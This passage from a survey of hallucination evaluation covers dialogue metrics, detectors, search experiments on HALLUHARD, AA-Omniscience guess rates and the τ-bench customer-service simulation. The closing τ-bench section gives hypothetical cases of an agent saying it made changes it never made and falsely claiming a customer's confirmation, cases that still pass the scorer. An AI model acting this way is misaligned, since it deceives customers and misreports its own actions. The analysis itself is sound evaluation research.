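The check and a hand-written slot-matching script agreed on 93.3% of restaurant descriptions from competing systems when the task was only to separate correct texts from faulty ones. On a smaller, expert-labelled set of outputs from one system, the check was right 97.8% of the time and the script 99.5%. The errors in these texts were natural, but the sentences were short and formulaic. On descriptions written by people, which vary more in wording, accuracy fell to 70.0% for the check and 88.5% for the script.

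The script also makes mistakes. Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 cases where their entailment-based method disagreed with it, and judged their method right in 45. The script had missed phrases such as "with full service", which no slot supported. An entailment model can catch additions that nobody anticipated, but theirs also rejected some correct paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price under £20.

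All these measures assume that the dialogue act or the input data is correct. If the policy recommends a restaurant that the search results don't support, as ChatGPT did in Pan and colleagues' study, a sentence that accurately expresses the recommendation will still pass.

### Word overlap in open conversation

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, the reference is usually a passage of text. The simplest measure, which Shuster and colleagues call Knowledge F1, counts the words that a reply shares with the passage:

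Knowledge F1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reply + words in the passage)

Suppose the passage reads, "Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray dominated men's tennis for about fifteen years and so became known as the Big Four." It has 24 words. A chatbot replies, "The Big Four of men's tennis are Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal, Novak Djokovic and Andy Murray." The reply has 16 words and shares 14 with the passage, so its score is 2 × 14 ÷ (24 + 16), or 0.70. If the chatbot names Andy Roddick instead of Andy Murray, the reply is false, but it still shares 13 words and scores 0.65.

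Some errors don't change the score. "I like Roger Federer the most" and "I like Roger Nadal the most" each share three words with the passage and score 0.20, although Roger Nadal doesn't exist. A good answer can also score zero. If a user asks whether Murray belonged to the Big Four, "Yes, he did, with three others" is correct but shares no words with the passage.

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, found this weakness in real output using BEGIN, a collection of 12,288 replies from four systems, each trained separately on Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG and TopicalChat. Three annotators classified each reply. By majority vote, 23.5% of replies were fully supported by the passage given to the system, 70.1% were not fully supported, and 6.4% were too generic to convey information. The errors were natural because they occurred in replies that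 were meant to draw on the passage.

The researchers then scored the replies with measures of word overlap and of similarity in meaning. Supported replies generally scored higher than unsupported ones. But under every measure, unsupported replies that copied long phrases from the passage scored higher on average than supported replies that paraphrased it. Generic replies such as "I'm not sure about this topic" tended to score below unsupported ones. A developer who chose the system with the highest overlap might therefore favour one that copies the passage over one that replies that it is unsure.

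The measures also worked less well with longer sources. They gave supported and unsupported replies nearly identical scores on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, whose source passages average 215 and 271 words, compared with 27 for Wizard of Wikipedia. For overlap measures, this is partly because a short reply can contain only a small fraction of the words in a long passage.

### Entailment models on dialogue

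Entailment models did poorly on BEGIN, although they should cope better with paraphrase. Dziri and colleagues trained several on standard entailment datasets and others on examples they had made for the purpose. None had an average F1 above 46% across the three labels. Individual annotators matched the majority label with a precision of 96.4%.

The scores are somewhat unfair to the standard models. To convert the models' outputs into BEGIN's labels, the researchers treated "contradiction" as unsupported and "neutral" as generic. But a remark that goes beyond the passage is neutral towards it and unsupported under BEGIN's labels, so a model that correctly classified it as neutral would be marked wrong. The models trained on purpose-made examples used BEGIN's own labels and avoided this problem, but their F1 scores were still only about 41% to 46%. Their training examples contained induced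 errors, such as swapped names and negated sentences, while BEGIN tested them on natural errors.

*DialFact* (2021) found that fact-checking models trained on non-dialogue text also performed poorly on dialogues grounded in Wikipedia. A conversational reply often contains pronouns that only make sense given earlier turns, and it mixes facts with greetings and opinions.

### Asking questions about the reply

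Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, break the comparison into smaller steps. Their measure, Q² (for question generation and question answering), works as follows:

1. Software marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. A neural network writes a question to which each marked phrase is the answer.
3. A second network answers the question from the reply alone. If it doesn't return the marked phrase, the program discards the question as faulty.
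4. The second network answers the remaining questions from the passage.
5. An entailment model compares the two answers, so that "LA" can match "Los Angeles". Matching answers score 1, while contradictory or missing ones score 0. If the relation is neutral, the score is the overlap in words.
6. The program averages the scores.

In one of their examples, a chatbot's reply describes coffee as very acidic, while the passage describes it as slightly acidic. The program generates the question "What is very acidic?" The passage has no answer, so the question scores 0. The questions and answers also show a developer which phrase caused the low score, which Knowledge F1 doesn't.

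Three of Q²'s developers labelled 1,088 replies from two Wizard of Wikipedia systems. The systems had produced the errors themselves, but the developers chose clear, coherent examples and skipped pure chit-chat. With a cut-off of 0.5, Q² matched the human labels on 77.3% of replies, compared with 65.3% for an entailment model given the whole reply at once. Q² flagged 86.7% of the inconsistent replies, but also about a third of the consistent ones.

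Automatic measures appear to agree with people far better on whole systems than on single replies. Honovich and colleagues simulated systems by mixing the labelled replies so that 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% were inconsistent, then compared the ranking by Q² with the true ranking. The average correlation was 0.98, where 1 means the same order. Even simple word overlap reached 0.88. Mistakes about single replies largely cancel out when a program averages the scores of hundreds of replies. However, the simulated systems drew on the same pool of replies, so they did not differ much in style. Real systems might differ more, and a measure that rewards copying could then rank them wrongly. These results support using Q² to compare similar versions of a system, but not to block individual replies before users see them.

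### Detectors trained on swapped names

A detector is a network trained on labelled examples to recognise hallucinations. Training requires many examples, and human labels are expensive, so researchers often create the hallucinations themselves.

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, built FADE, a set of replies containing false facts. They started with conversations about films, books, music and sport, each linked to a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as who directed which film. They then used software to replace names in the replies. It might change the director Christopher Nolan to Steven Spielberg, a similar person, or to Joe Biden, a very different one. It might also use a name that the graph links to Nolan, such as *The Dark Knight Rises*, in the wrong place.

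The best-known results are an F1 of 75.6% for finding the false names and 90.8% for deciding whether an utterance contained one. Both come from a mixture that included extra names from outside the graph and in which all the errors were induced. The scores were 63.4% and 77.7% on a mixture designed to match the proportions of errors in a real system's output.

The drop occurs because the most common type of hallucination is also the hardest to detect. People who read 800 replies from a GPT-2 system found that this type was a plausible substitute, such as Spielberg for Nolan. Detectors had an F1 of 64.1% for names and 74.8% for utterances on these substitutions. Test sets with many absurd substitutions therefore make a detector look better than it would be in use.

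Das and colleagues also tested their detectors on BEGIN and FaithDial without further training. The best scores were 55.1% and 71.4%, below the 61.1% and 81.6% of the best earlier detector. They conclude that the detectors generalise well, which overstates these results. They note, more convincingly, that these collections contain different errors, mostly extra information rather than misplaced names. Transfer was also poor in the other direction, with a detector trained on BEGIN scoring only 15.4% on 500 human-verified examples, most of which came from FADE.

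### Learning the style of the mistake

Asking a language model to write the false replies produces more varied errors than swapping names. But the false replies may also differ from the true ones in length, tone or vocabulary, and a detector can learn to rely on those differences instead of the errors.

Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove such clues. They had a language model describe the style of the correct replies in three conversation datasets, including one of sales dialogues. Other models then wrote hallucinated replies in the same style. By several statistical measures, these replies were 7% to 12% closer to the correct ones than hallucinated replies written without the style instructions.

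Detectors trained on these data had an average F1 of 0.938. But the test examples were generated in the same way as the training examples, so every error was one that a model had been told to write. Three-quarters of the replies in each dataset were hallucinated, so if the F1 is for that class, flagging every reply would score 0.857. Xie and colleagues found that the detectors also worked on errors written by other language models, which makes it less likely that they had learnt only patterns specific to one model. A model told to write a hallucination may still behave differently from one that makes a mistake.

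Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, tested this by including both natural and induced errors. For the natural part, five language models wrote 91,785 replies based on passages from FaithDial, with instructions to stay within the passage. GPT-4 then labelled 23.6% of these replies as hallucinated. For the induced part, GPT-4 wrote 36,714 deliberately false or unsupported replies, which the researchers combined with 18,357 correct ones from FaithDial. They trained a small language model, HalluJudge, on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest.

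HalluJudge beat every version of GPT-4 on the full test set, with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean replies) of 84.9 out of 100. The separate results are very different. The last column below is calculated from the published accuracy, the average recall and the share of natural replies that GPT-4 had labelled as hallucinated.

| Judge model | Macro F1, induced errors | Macro F1, natural errors | Natural hallucinations found |
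|---|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 98.1 | 58.6 | about 18% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 version | 80.5 | 72.2 | about 46% |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 | 70.7 | about 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5 | 53.5 | about 12% |

HalluJudge was almost perfect on induced errors but missed about four out of five natural ones. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model may be too small, but the way the data was built is a likelier explanation. In the induced part, GPT-4 wrote all the hallucinated replies, while the correct ones came from FaithDial, which people had written and edited. A detector could therefore score very well by recognising GPT-4's prose, without checking any facts. Size could explain HalluJudge's low score on natural errors, but not why it did so much better than GPT-4 on induced ones.

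HalluJudge misses most natural errors, so the hallucination rates the paper reports with it make the systems look more reliable than they are. It found hallucinations in 2.8% of GPT-4o's replies and in 3% to 10% of replies from the five models used for the natural part. Its average for those five models was about 6%, compared with a combined rate of 23.6% based on GPT-4's labels.

GPT-4's labels are also an imperfect standard, since those for the natural part came from a model rather than people. GPT-4 saw a correct reply for comparison when labelling, which should have helped. The results in the table therefore measure agreement with GPT-4 when it had a correct reply to compare against. When the same version later judged the replies without one, its macro F1 against its earlier labels was only 69.3.

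### Judge models against human labels

In *FineDialFact*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared judge models with people on natural errors. They had several language models continue conversations from HybriDialogue, in which people seek information, and OpenDialKG, the source of FADE's conversations. They mixed in some of the original human replies, then used a language model to split each reply into atomic facts, the smallest statements that a checker can assess separately. Software retrieved Wikipedia passages for each fact. Two annotators chose the relevant passages and decided whether these supported the fact, refuted it or did not contain enough information. A third settled disagreements.

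Of the 1,000 facts, the evidence supported 381, refuted 97 and was insufficient for 522. The error rate is 9.7% if only refuted facts count as errors, and 61.9% if those with insufficient evidence count too. The second figure partly reflects the limits of the search, since the software may not have retrieved the passage that supports a true fact. Fan and colleagues' judge for HALLUHARD has a more specific task, because it opens the sources that the model cites.

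The two annotators agreed on about 78% of facts in each dataset. When they disagreed, the third annotator chose one of their labels, so on average each annotator matched the final label on about 89% of facts. Among judge models with a plain instruction, DeepSeek-R1 did best. It scored 87% on OpenDialKG, close to a single human annotator, but only 76% on HybriDialogue, well below one. The comparison slightly favours the annotators because their own answers determined the final labels.

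Accuracy also hides errors on the rarest label. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama was right on 77% of HybriDialogue facts, slightly more than GPT-4o with a plain instruction. But its F1, which gives all three labels equal weight, was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for GPT-4o. Only 55 of the 500 HybriDialogue facts were refuted, so a judge can miss many false claims and still be accurate overall. Asking models to reason step by step helped, and the best F1 on HybriDialogue was 0.75, or 0.74 in the conference version by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026).

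These results are more encouraging than the scores on DiaHalu, where several detectors did about as well as random labels. But DiaHalu's detectors had to find any of several faults in a whole conversation, while these judges received one short fact and some retrieved evidence. The 2025 preprint used models from 2024 and early 2025 as judges, and current ones would probably do better.

Splitting a reply into facts can distort them. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the splits and gave them an average score of 0.88 out of 1, so some facts had lost or changed part of their meaning before the judge read them. A reply can also mislead when every statement in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, by Zheng, Lapata and Pan, tested existing methods on true statements rearranged into misleading narratives. The methods distinguished these from honest accounts with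 an area under the ROC curve below 65%, where guessing gives 50%. These texts were not dialogues, but a customer-service agent could mislead in the same way by saying that a customer cancelled and the hotel then charged them, when the charge came first.

### Personas, opinions and true statements without a source

Existing measures treat opinions differently. BEGIN's annotators had to mark personal stories and opinions as unsupported. Q² is designed to ignore them by discarding questions that have "I" or "you" as the subject or contain "my" or "your". A chatbot's statement that it likes Djokovic best would count as a hallucination under BEGIN's rule, whereas Q²'s rule is meant to exclude it from checking.

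Ignoring opinions reliably is also hard. In one conversation, a chatbot correctly described purple as lying between red and blue, but added that purple was its favourite colour. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", extracted "my favorite color" as the chatbot's answer, found a different answer in the passage, and lowered the score. In a random sample of replies, about 20% produced no usable questions, so Honovich and colleagues used the entailment model for those instead.

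With its filter for personal questions switched off, Q² was right 74.5% of the time when judging whether a persona's line conflicted with its character description or an earlier line, compared with 67.4% for an entailment model alone. The labels are debatable because they treat "I'm a manager" and "I'm a doctor" as a contradiction, although one person can be both. The test also measures only consistency, not whether a user has mistaken the persona for a real person.

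True statements that the source passage doesn't support are also hard to score. If a chatbot correctly adds that Djokovic has been ranked among the world's top ten, a measure that checks replies only against the passage can't distinguish this from an invented ranking. Searching a wider source such as Wikipedia would settle many claims about famous players, but few about whether a small hotel serves breakfast. Counting the unresolved claims as false penalises useful knowledge, but counting them as true means some inventions go undetected.

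Honovich and colleagues propose sorting the parts of a reply into chit-chat, persona and facts, then checking each part against its own reference. This would suit conversation better than using a single passage as the reference, but the sorting is difficult. For example, "I stayed at the Pickwick last summer and loved the free breakfast" combines personal history, an opinion and a claim that the hotel's breakfast is free. A program would have to separate these before checking any of them.

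## Experiments on open-domain conversation with and without search

Scoring a system's replies measures how often it makes unsupported claims but doesn't identify what would prevent them. To test whether search reduces these claims, researchers can ask the same model the same questions twice, once using only its parameters and once with a search tool, and check both sets of replies in the same way. If the rates of unsupported claims differ by more than chance, access to search is the likely cause.

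### Retrieval in 2021

In an early experiment of this kind, Shuster and colleagues compared neural networks that wrote replies from the conversation alone with networks that also received documents from Wikipedia. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes one of their retrieval methods, which converts the conversation and each document into lists of numbers and scores how well they match. A remark about "the Swiss who won eight Wimbledons" could therefore retrieve an article on Roger Federer without naming him. In tests on Wizard of Wikipedia, the software searched all of Wikipedia and passed five documents to the network, which wrote the next line from those documents and the conversation.

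Shuster and colleagues found that networks hallucinated regardless of their size or training data. Retrieval significantly reduced hallucination, including on material unlike the training data, and the best systems could still hold a conversation. More faithful systems do not always converse well, because a system can become faithful simply by reciting its sources, as CTRL often did in the audit by Dziri and colleagues.

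Wikipedia was the only source in these experiments. Current models write their own search queries and can search the open web, so they can get more from search. But they also hold far more knowledge in their parameters, which leaves fewer gaps for search to fill. Because they already answer most easy questions correctly, measuring the effect of search on them requires harder questions.

### Making a model cite its sources

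Fan and colleagues designed HALLUHARD, released in February 2026, to be hard even for models with web search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and a witness will testify that, the night before, the mechanic talked about going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The question is whether a court would admit this testimony. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with between 5 and 30. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so the models' training data could have included them.

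After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far, so each conversation has three replies. Every question comes with the request for citations. In the legal conversations, every sentence that relies on a legal authority or other outside source must end with a citation.

A program then picks out only the claims that come with a citation, so uncited claims go unchecked. For each claim, a judge model searches the web in up to five rounds, opens promising pages and PDFs, and checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. Partial support counts as none, and a real court case with the wrong year counts as a false reference. The judge does not count admissions of uncertainty, or claims whose sources it cannot open for technical reasons, as hallucinations.

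Replies about programming seldom cite anything, so the judge instead looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to nonexistent software. One such error fails the whole reply.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. The judge matched their consensus on 97.0% of decisions about whether a source existed and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5% of these decisions, respectively. SAFE, an older checker that uses only the short extracts on a search results page, matched them on 81.8% of decisions about support. Full text should help, because the evidence for a technical claim is often in a table or footnote that the extracts leave out.

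However, the sample is small. The judge's advantage over SAFE is about seven claims, and with sampling error its true agreement could be anywhere from about 82% to 94%. The judge disagreed with the students on roughly one in eight decisions about whether a claim was supported, which could shift a model's rate by several points if most of its errors went in the same direction.

### What search changed

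Fan and colleagues tested search on two models from late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. They did not test search on Google's models because the judge could not open the links those models returned, or on openly available models because their standard interfaces offered no search. To limit costs, they used 100 opening questions each in law, research and medicine and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per reply. The table shows the share of claims that failed, except in programming, where it shows the share of replies that failed.

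| Subject | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. The rate rose slightly for Opus in programming and for GPT-5.2-thinking in law, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance. The largest improvements came in research and medicine, where about three-quarters or more of the claims had failed without search. Even with search, about three in ten of Opus's cited claims on medicine failed.

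With search, each model used its own company's search tool with the default settings. The gap between the two models therefore reflects the search tools as well as the models.

Search eliminated most false references but left many claims unsupported by the cited source, most clearly on the research questions. There, false references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Unsupported claims fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

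These two kinds of failure overlap, because a paper that does not exist cannot support a claim. Subtracting the share of claims with false references from the share with either failure gives the share that have a correct reference to a source that does not support them.

| Research questions | All failed claims | False reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
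| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2-thinking's improvement came from fewer false references. The share of claims that cited a real source that did not support them barely changed. These errors may be harder for readers to catch than an invented paper, because the link works and the title looks relevant.

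The contents of search results explain much of this pattern. They usually include a paper's title and URL, which a model can copy into its reply, but a claim about the paper's method or findings may depend on a detail deep in the text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. The judge could open them, so it checked some claims against text that the models had not retrieved. Fan and colleagues also suggest that models memorize titles better than contents, since many web pages repeat a paper's title and few repeat its finer details.

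Opus cited encyclopaedic sources far more often, whereas GPT-5.2-thinking more often retrieved research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in unsupported claims. If they are right, part of Opus's advantage came from citing sources that were easier to read and summarise, and a researcher who needs the original papers would benefit less.

### Bigger models and longer reasoning

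Without search, newer and larger models generally hallucinated less. OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5-nano, had an average hallucination rate of 85.1%, compared with 71.8% for the standard GPT-5 and 58.8% for its successor, GPT-5.2. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79.5%, compared with 60.0% for the larger Opus.

Reasoning before answering reduced hallucination in some models but not others. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning and 28.8% with a little, then rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Opus's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better on average than its ordinary one (76.8% against 75.8%).

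Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer, more detailed replies when they reason more, which leaves more room for error. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 at high reasoning effort. The judge checked at most five claims per reply, so the published rates do not measure the total number of false claims in a long reply.

Randomness in word choice made almost no difference. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most probable one. Opus had an average rate of 60.0% at a temperature of 0, where it nearly always picks the most probable word, and 59.6% at a temperature of 1. Most of these errors were therefore not cases where the model favoured the right answer but happened to pick a wrong word.

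### Errors over later turns

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models building on their own mistakes. If the first answer includes an invented paper, that paper becomes part of the text the model uses to write the second.

They found some direct evidence by tracking false references in the research conversations. Across models, between 3.7% and 20.5% of the false references in a first reply appeared again later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 out of 166, and Opus repeated 10 out of 256. Exact repetition is probably too rare in most models to explain much of the rise. An invented reference could also lead to further errors without reappearing, for instance if the model describes later work that supposedly built on it, but this count would miss such cases.

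Another possible explanation for the greater number of errors in later replies is that follow-up questions call for more obscure facts. In the legal conversations, the researchers told the model playing the user to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. An opening question about whether testimony is admissible may need only a well-known rule of evidence, while the follow-up may ask which courts have applied an exception to it. Chen and colleagues' evidence of "snowballing" in DiaHalu had a similar weakness.

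In programming conversations, hallucination rates fell in later turns. Fan and colleagues observed that these conversations usually began with a broad request to build something, then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one unusual case, which left fewer opportunities for invented code. This suggests that the kind of question can matter more than its position in the conversation. To separate the two effects, researchers could correct the false references in half of the first replies, ask the same follow-up questions in both halves, and compare the second replies.

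### Obscure and fictitious items

Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on when models decline to answer. They wrote 350 short questions about art, research, geography, history and science. In art and research, half the questions concerned real but obscure items and half concerned items that did not exist, and both halves used the same templates. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represented "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, a work the researchers had made up.

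Models tended to decline questions about the fictitious items but gave wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training data, whereas a made-up title leaves no consistent trace. For an obscure work, the model may have enough information to connect an artist with a gallery but too little to give a painting's size. A guess also has some chance of being right, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe.

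This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure how often each item appeared in the training data. Made-up names may also sound made up, which could make a model more cautious regardless of its knowledge. In either case, tests built on fictitious items, such as Bang and colleagues' question about the Storyhouse bookstore, could overstate how cautious a chatbot would be about a little-known real shop.

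Reasoning made GPT-5.2 significantly more likely to decline to answer, especially on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's models less likely to decline. All of the models declined far more often in this experiment than in the long conversations. With a short question about a single fact, a model has a simple choice between answering and declining, but in a long reply it has to make that choice for every detail.

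### From hard questions to ordinary chat

Fan and colleagues chose subjects in which obscure details matter, because current models had nearly mastered the older tests. Opus 4.5's rate of 60% therefore does not mean that most of what it told its users was unsupported. They note that OpenAI's GPT-5 family had hallucination rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers on well-documented topics, even without web access. On HALLUHARD, GPT-5-thinking averaged 64.8%. The two tests use different judges and rules, but a gap this large shows that a model's hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what questions it was asked.

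Some opening questions may encourage models to make things up. One asks for five libraries that perform a particular networking task in Scala, a programming language with far fewer users than Python. If fewer than five exist, a model has to invent some or list fewer than five. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 63.3% of its replies about Scala and 28.7% of those about Python.

HALLUHARD requires citations, which also affects the result. A model without search fails if it explains a statistical method correctly but cites the wrong paper. In an ordinary chat, it might have given the same explanation without a citation and misled nobody. Search is best at finding references, so its measured benefit on HALLUHARD is probably larger than its benefit for replies that need no references.

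Casual conversation also contains errors that HALLUHARD doesn't measure. The judge skips uncited claims, so it would never check a chatbot's story about its holiday last summer, and search couldn't correct that kind of error. The simulated users ask for information and have no reason to joke or talk about their day. Comparing the same model with and without search is the most reliable part of the experiment, and the comparison applies best to users who ask specialised questions and want sources.

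### How often newer models guess

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released several stronger models since Fan and colleagues ran their tests. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, has figures from October and November 2026, but from a different kind of test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of that test, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. It measures both what a model can recall and whether it recognises the gaps in its knowledge.

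In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original with version 1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy and those it had made public, and added new ones. Most models score lower on this version, so older results are not comparable. Results from its public and private questions are almost identical across 86 models, so the leading models probably did not score well by memorising published answers.

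The company's best-known figure is what it calls the hallucination rate, though "guess rate" describes it better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as follows:

guess rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions declined)

The rate is a model's wrong answers as a share of all the questions it failed to answer correctly. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

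Calculating how often a model was wrong overall also requires its share of correct answers. Artificial Analysis publishes a net score, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The rest of this table can be calculated from its published figures, apart from small rounding errors. "Effort" is the setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

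| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high effort | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a higher guess rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly and so had fewer opportunities to guess. Artificial Analysis reports that only Fable 5.2 had a higher share of correct answers than GPT-6.2 Astra. Astra's share is therefore between Opus 5.5's 65% and Fable 5.2's 79%, which means it was wrong on between 12% and 21% of all questions, well below 59%.

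A model that knows very little can also have a low guess rate, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates on the company's list, at 8%. The formula also doesn't separate guesses from mistaken beliefs, because both count as wrong answers, and it leaves out lucky guesses, which count as correct.

Which model is best depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67 points, when each wrong answer deducts one point. If each wrong answer deducted nine points, the larger of the two penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Argon about 29, although Argon answered far fewer questions correctly. However, the models did not receive instructions with that penalty and might have declined to answer more often if they had.

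The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Gemini 4 Carbon's guess rate rose from 4% at medium effort to 11% at high effort, while Fan and colleagues found the opposite when they turned on reasoning in GPT-5.2. More reasoning may have led Carbon to attempt questions it would otherwise have declined, and it got some right and others wrong.

Models have still improved a great deal. When the test first appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. A year later, on a harder set of questions, all four models in the table gave at least three times as many correct answers as wrong ones.

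Companies also publish their own figures under the same name. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, and changed it to 2% within hours. Artificial Analysis put the model's guess rate at 50%. The gap reflects different ways of measuring, so comparing OpenAI's 2% with Carbon's 11% would wrongly suggest that Astra was the more cautious model.

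Another limitation of AA-Omniscience is that it tests factual recall one question at a time rather than in conversation, so it cannot show whether a model repeats something it made up earlier or goes along with a user's mistake. It may also make models that often decline to answer look more reliable than they are in long replies, because the models in Fan and colleagues' study declined much less often when they wrote at length. Carbon, for example, could admit that it doesn't know the size of a painting when asked directly, yet supply a figure in a long account of the artist's work.

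## Tests with simulated customers, in text and by voice

Testing a customer-service agent takes a whole conversation. A customer returning an item has to identify the order, learn what the company allows, choose an option and confirm it, and each step changes what the agent can truthfully say. Hiring people to hold thousands of such conversations would be slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the customer.

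### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), short for tool, agent and user, tests agents this way with an imaginary online shop and airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The airline has 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 50 tasks.

GPT-4 plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing the database. The tools enforce some of the policy. For example, if the agent enters a payment method that is not on the customer's account, the tool returns an error. Other rules, such as how many bags a passenger may check for free, depend on the agent reading the policy correctly.

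Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions so that only one final state of the database is correct under the policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with that state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, such as a price. The agent passes if both checks succeed. Nobody has to read the conversation, so scoring is fast and repeatable.

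GPT-4o, the best model tested, passed 61% of retail attempts and 35% of airline attempts. Its chance of passing all eight attempts at the same retail task was below 25%. That chance would have been about 2% if each attempt had an independent 61% chance of success, so the model must have consistently passed some tasks and consistently failed others.

### One task from start to finish

In one retail task, GPT-4 plays Mei Davis, who is in debt, sad and very brief. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. A successful conversation could go like this:

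1. The customer makes both requests and gives her name and postcode.
2. The agent uses one tool to find her account and another to read the order. The bottle cost $54.04.
3. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The agent looks up cheaper beds and chairs and works out that the exchange would save $41.64.
4. The agent explains the rule and gives both amounts. The customer chooses the return.
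5. After she confirms, the agent calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card.

To pass, the agent must have made this return and no other change to the database, and its messages must contain "54.04" and "41.64".

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure in what appears to be the same task. The agent tried to exchange the chair and bed after the order had lost the "delivered" status that the policy requires for an exchange. The exchange tool checks the status and returns an error, so the attempt could not have changed the database. But no tool can stop an agent from telling the customer that the exchange has gone through.

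### Which inventions lower the score

The scoring rule treats false statements very differently depending on their consequences. These examples are hypothetical replies in the Mei Davis task.

| What the agent does | Final database | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Says it has returned the bottle, but never calls the tool | Wrong, because the return is missing | Fail |
| Invents a larger saving on the exchange, so the customer chooses that | Wrong, because it shows an exchange | Fail |
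| Makes the return but gives an invented figure instead of $41.64 | Correct | Fail, because a required figure is missing |
| Makes the return, gives both figures, and promises the refund by tomorrow with no basis | Correct | Pass |
| Makes the return without asking, then says that the customer confirmed it | Correct | Pass |

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score may not be enough to make a conversation successful, since an agent could issue the return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass.

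An agent that falsely claims to have taken an action can also pass when the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. Suppose a customer asks for a flight change that the policy forbids, and the agent replies that it has made the change but calls no tool. The database is still correct, so the agent gets the same score as one that refused, unless the task also requires particular words in the reply.

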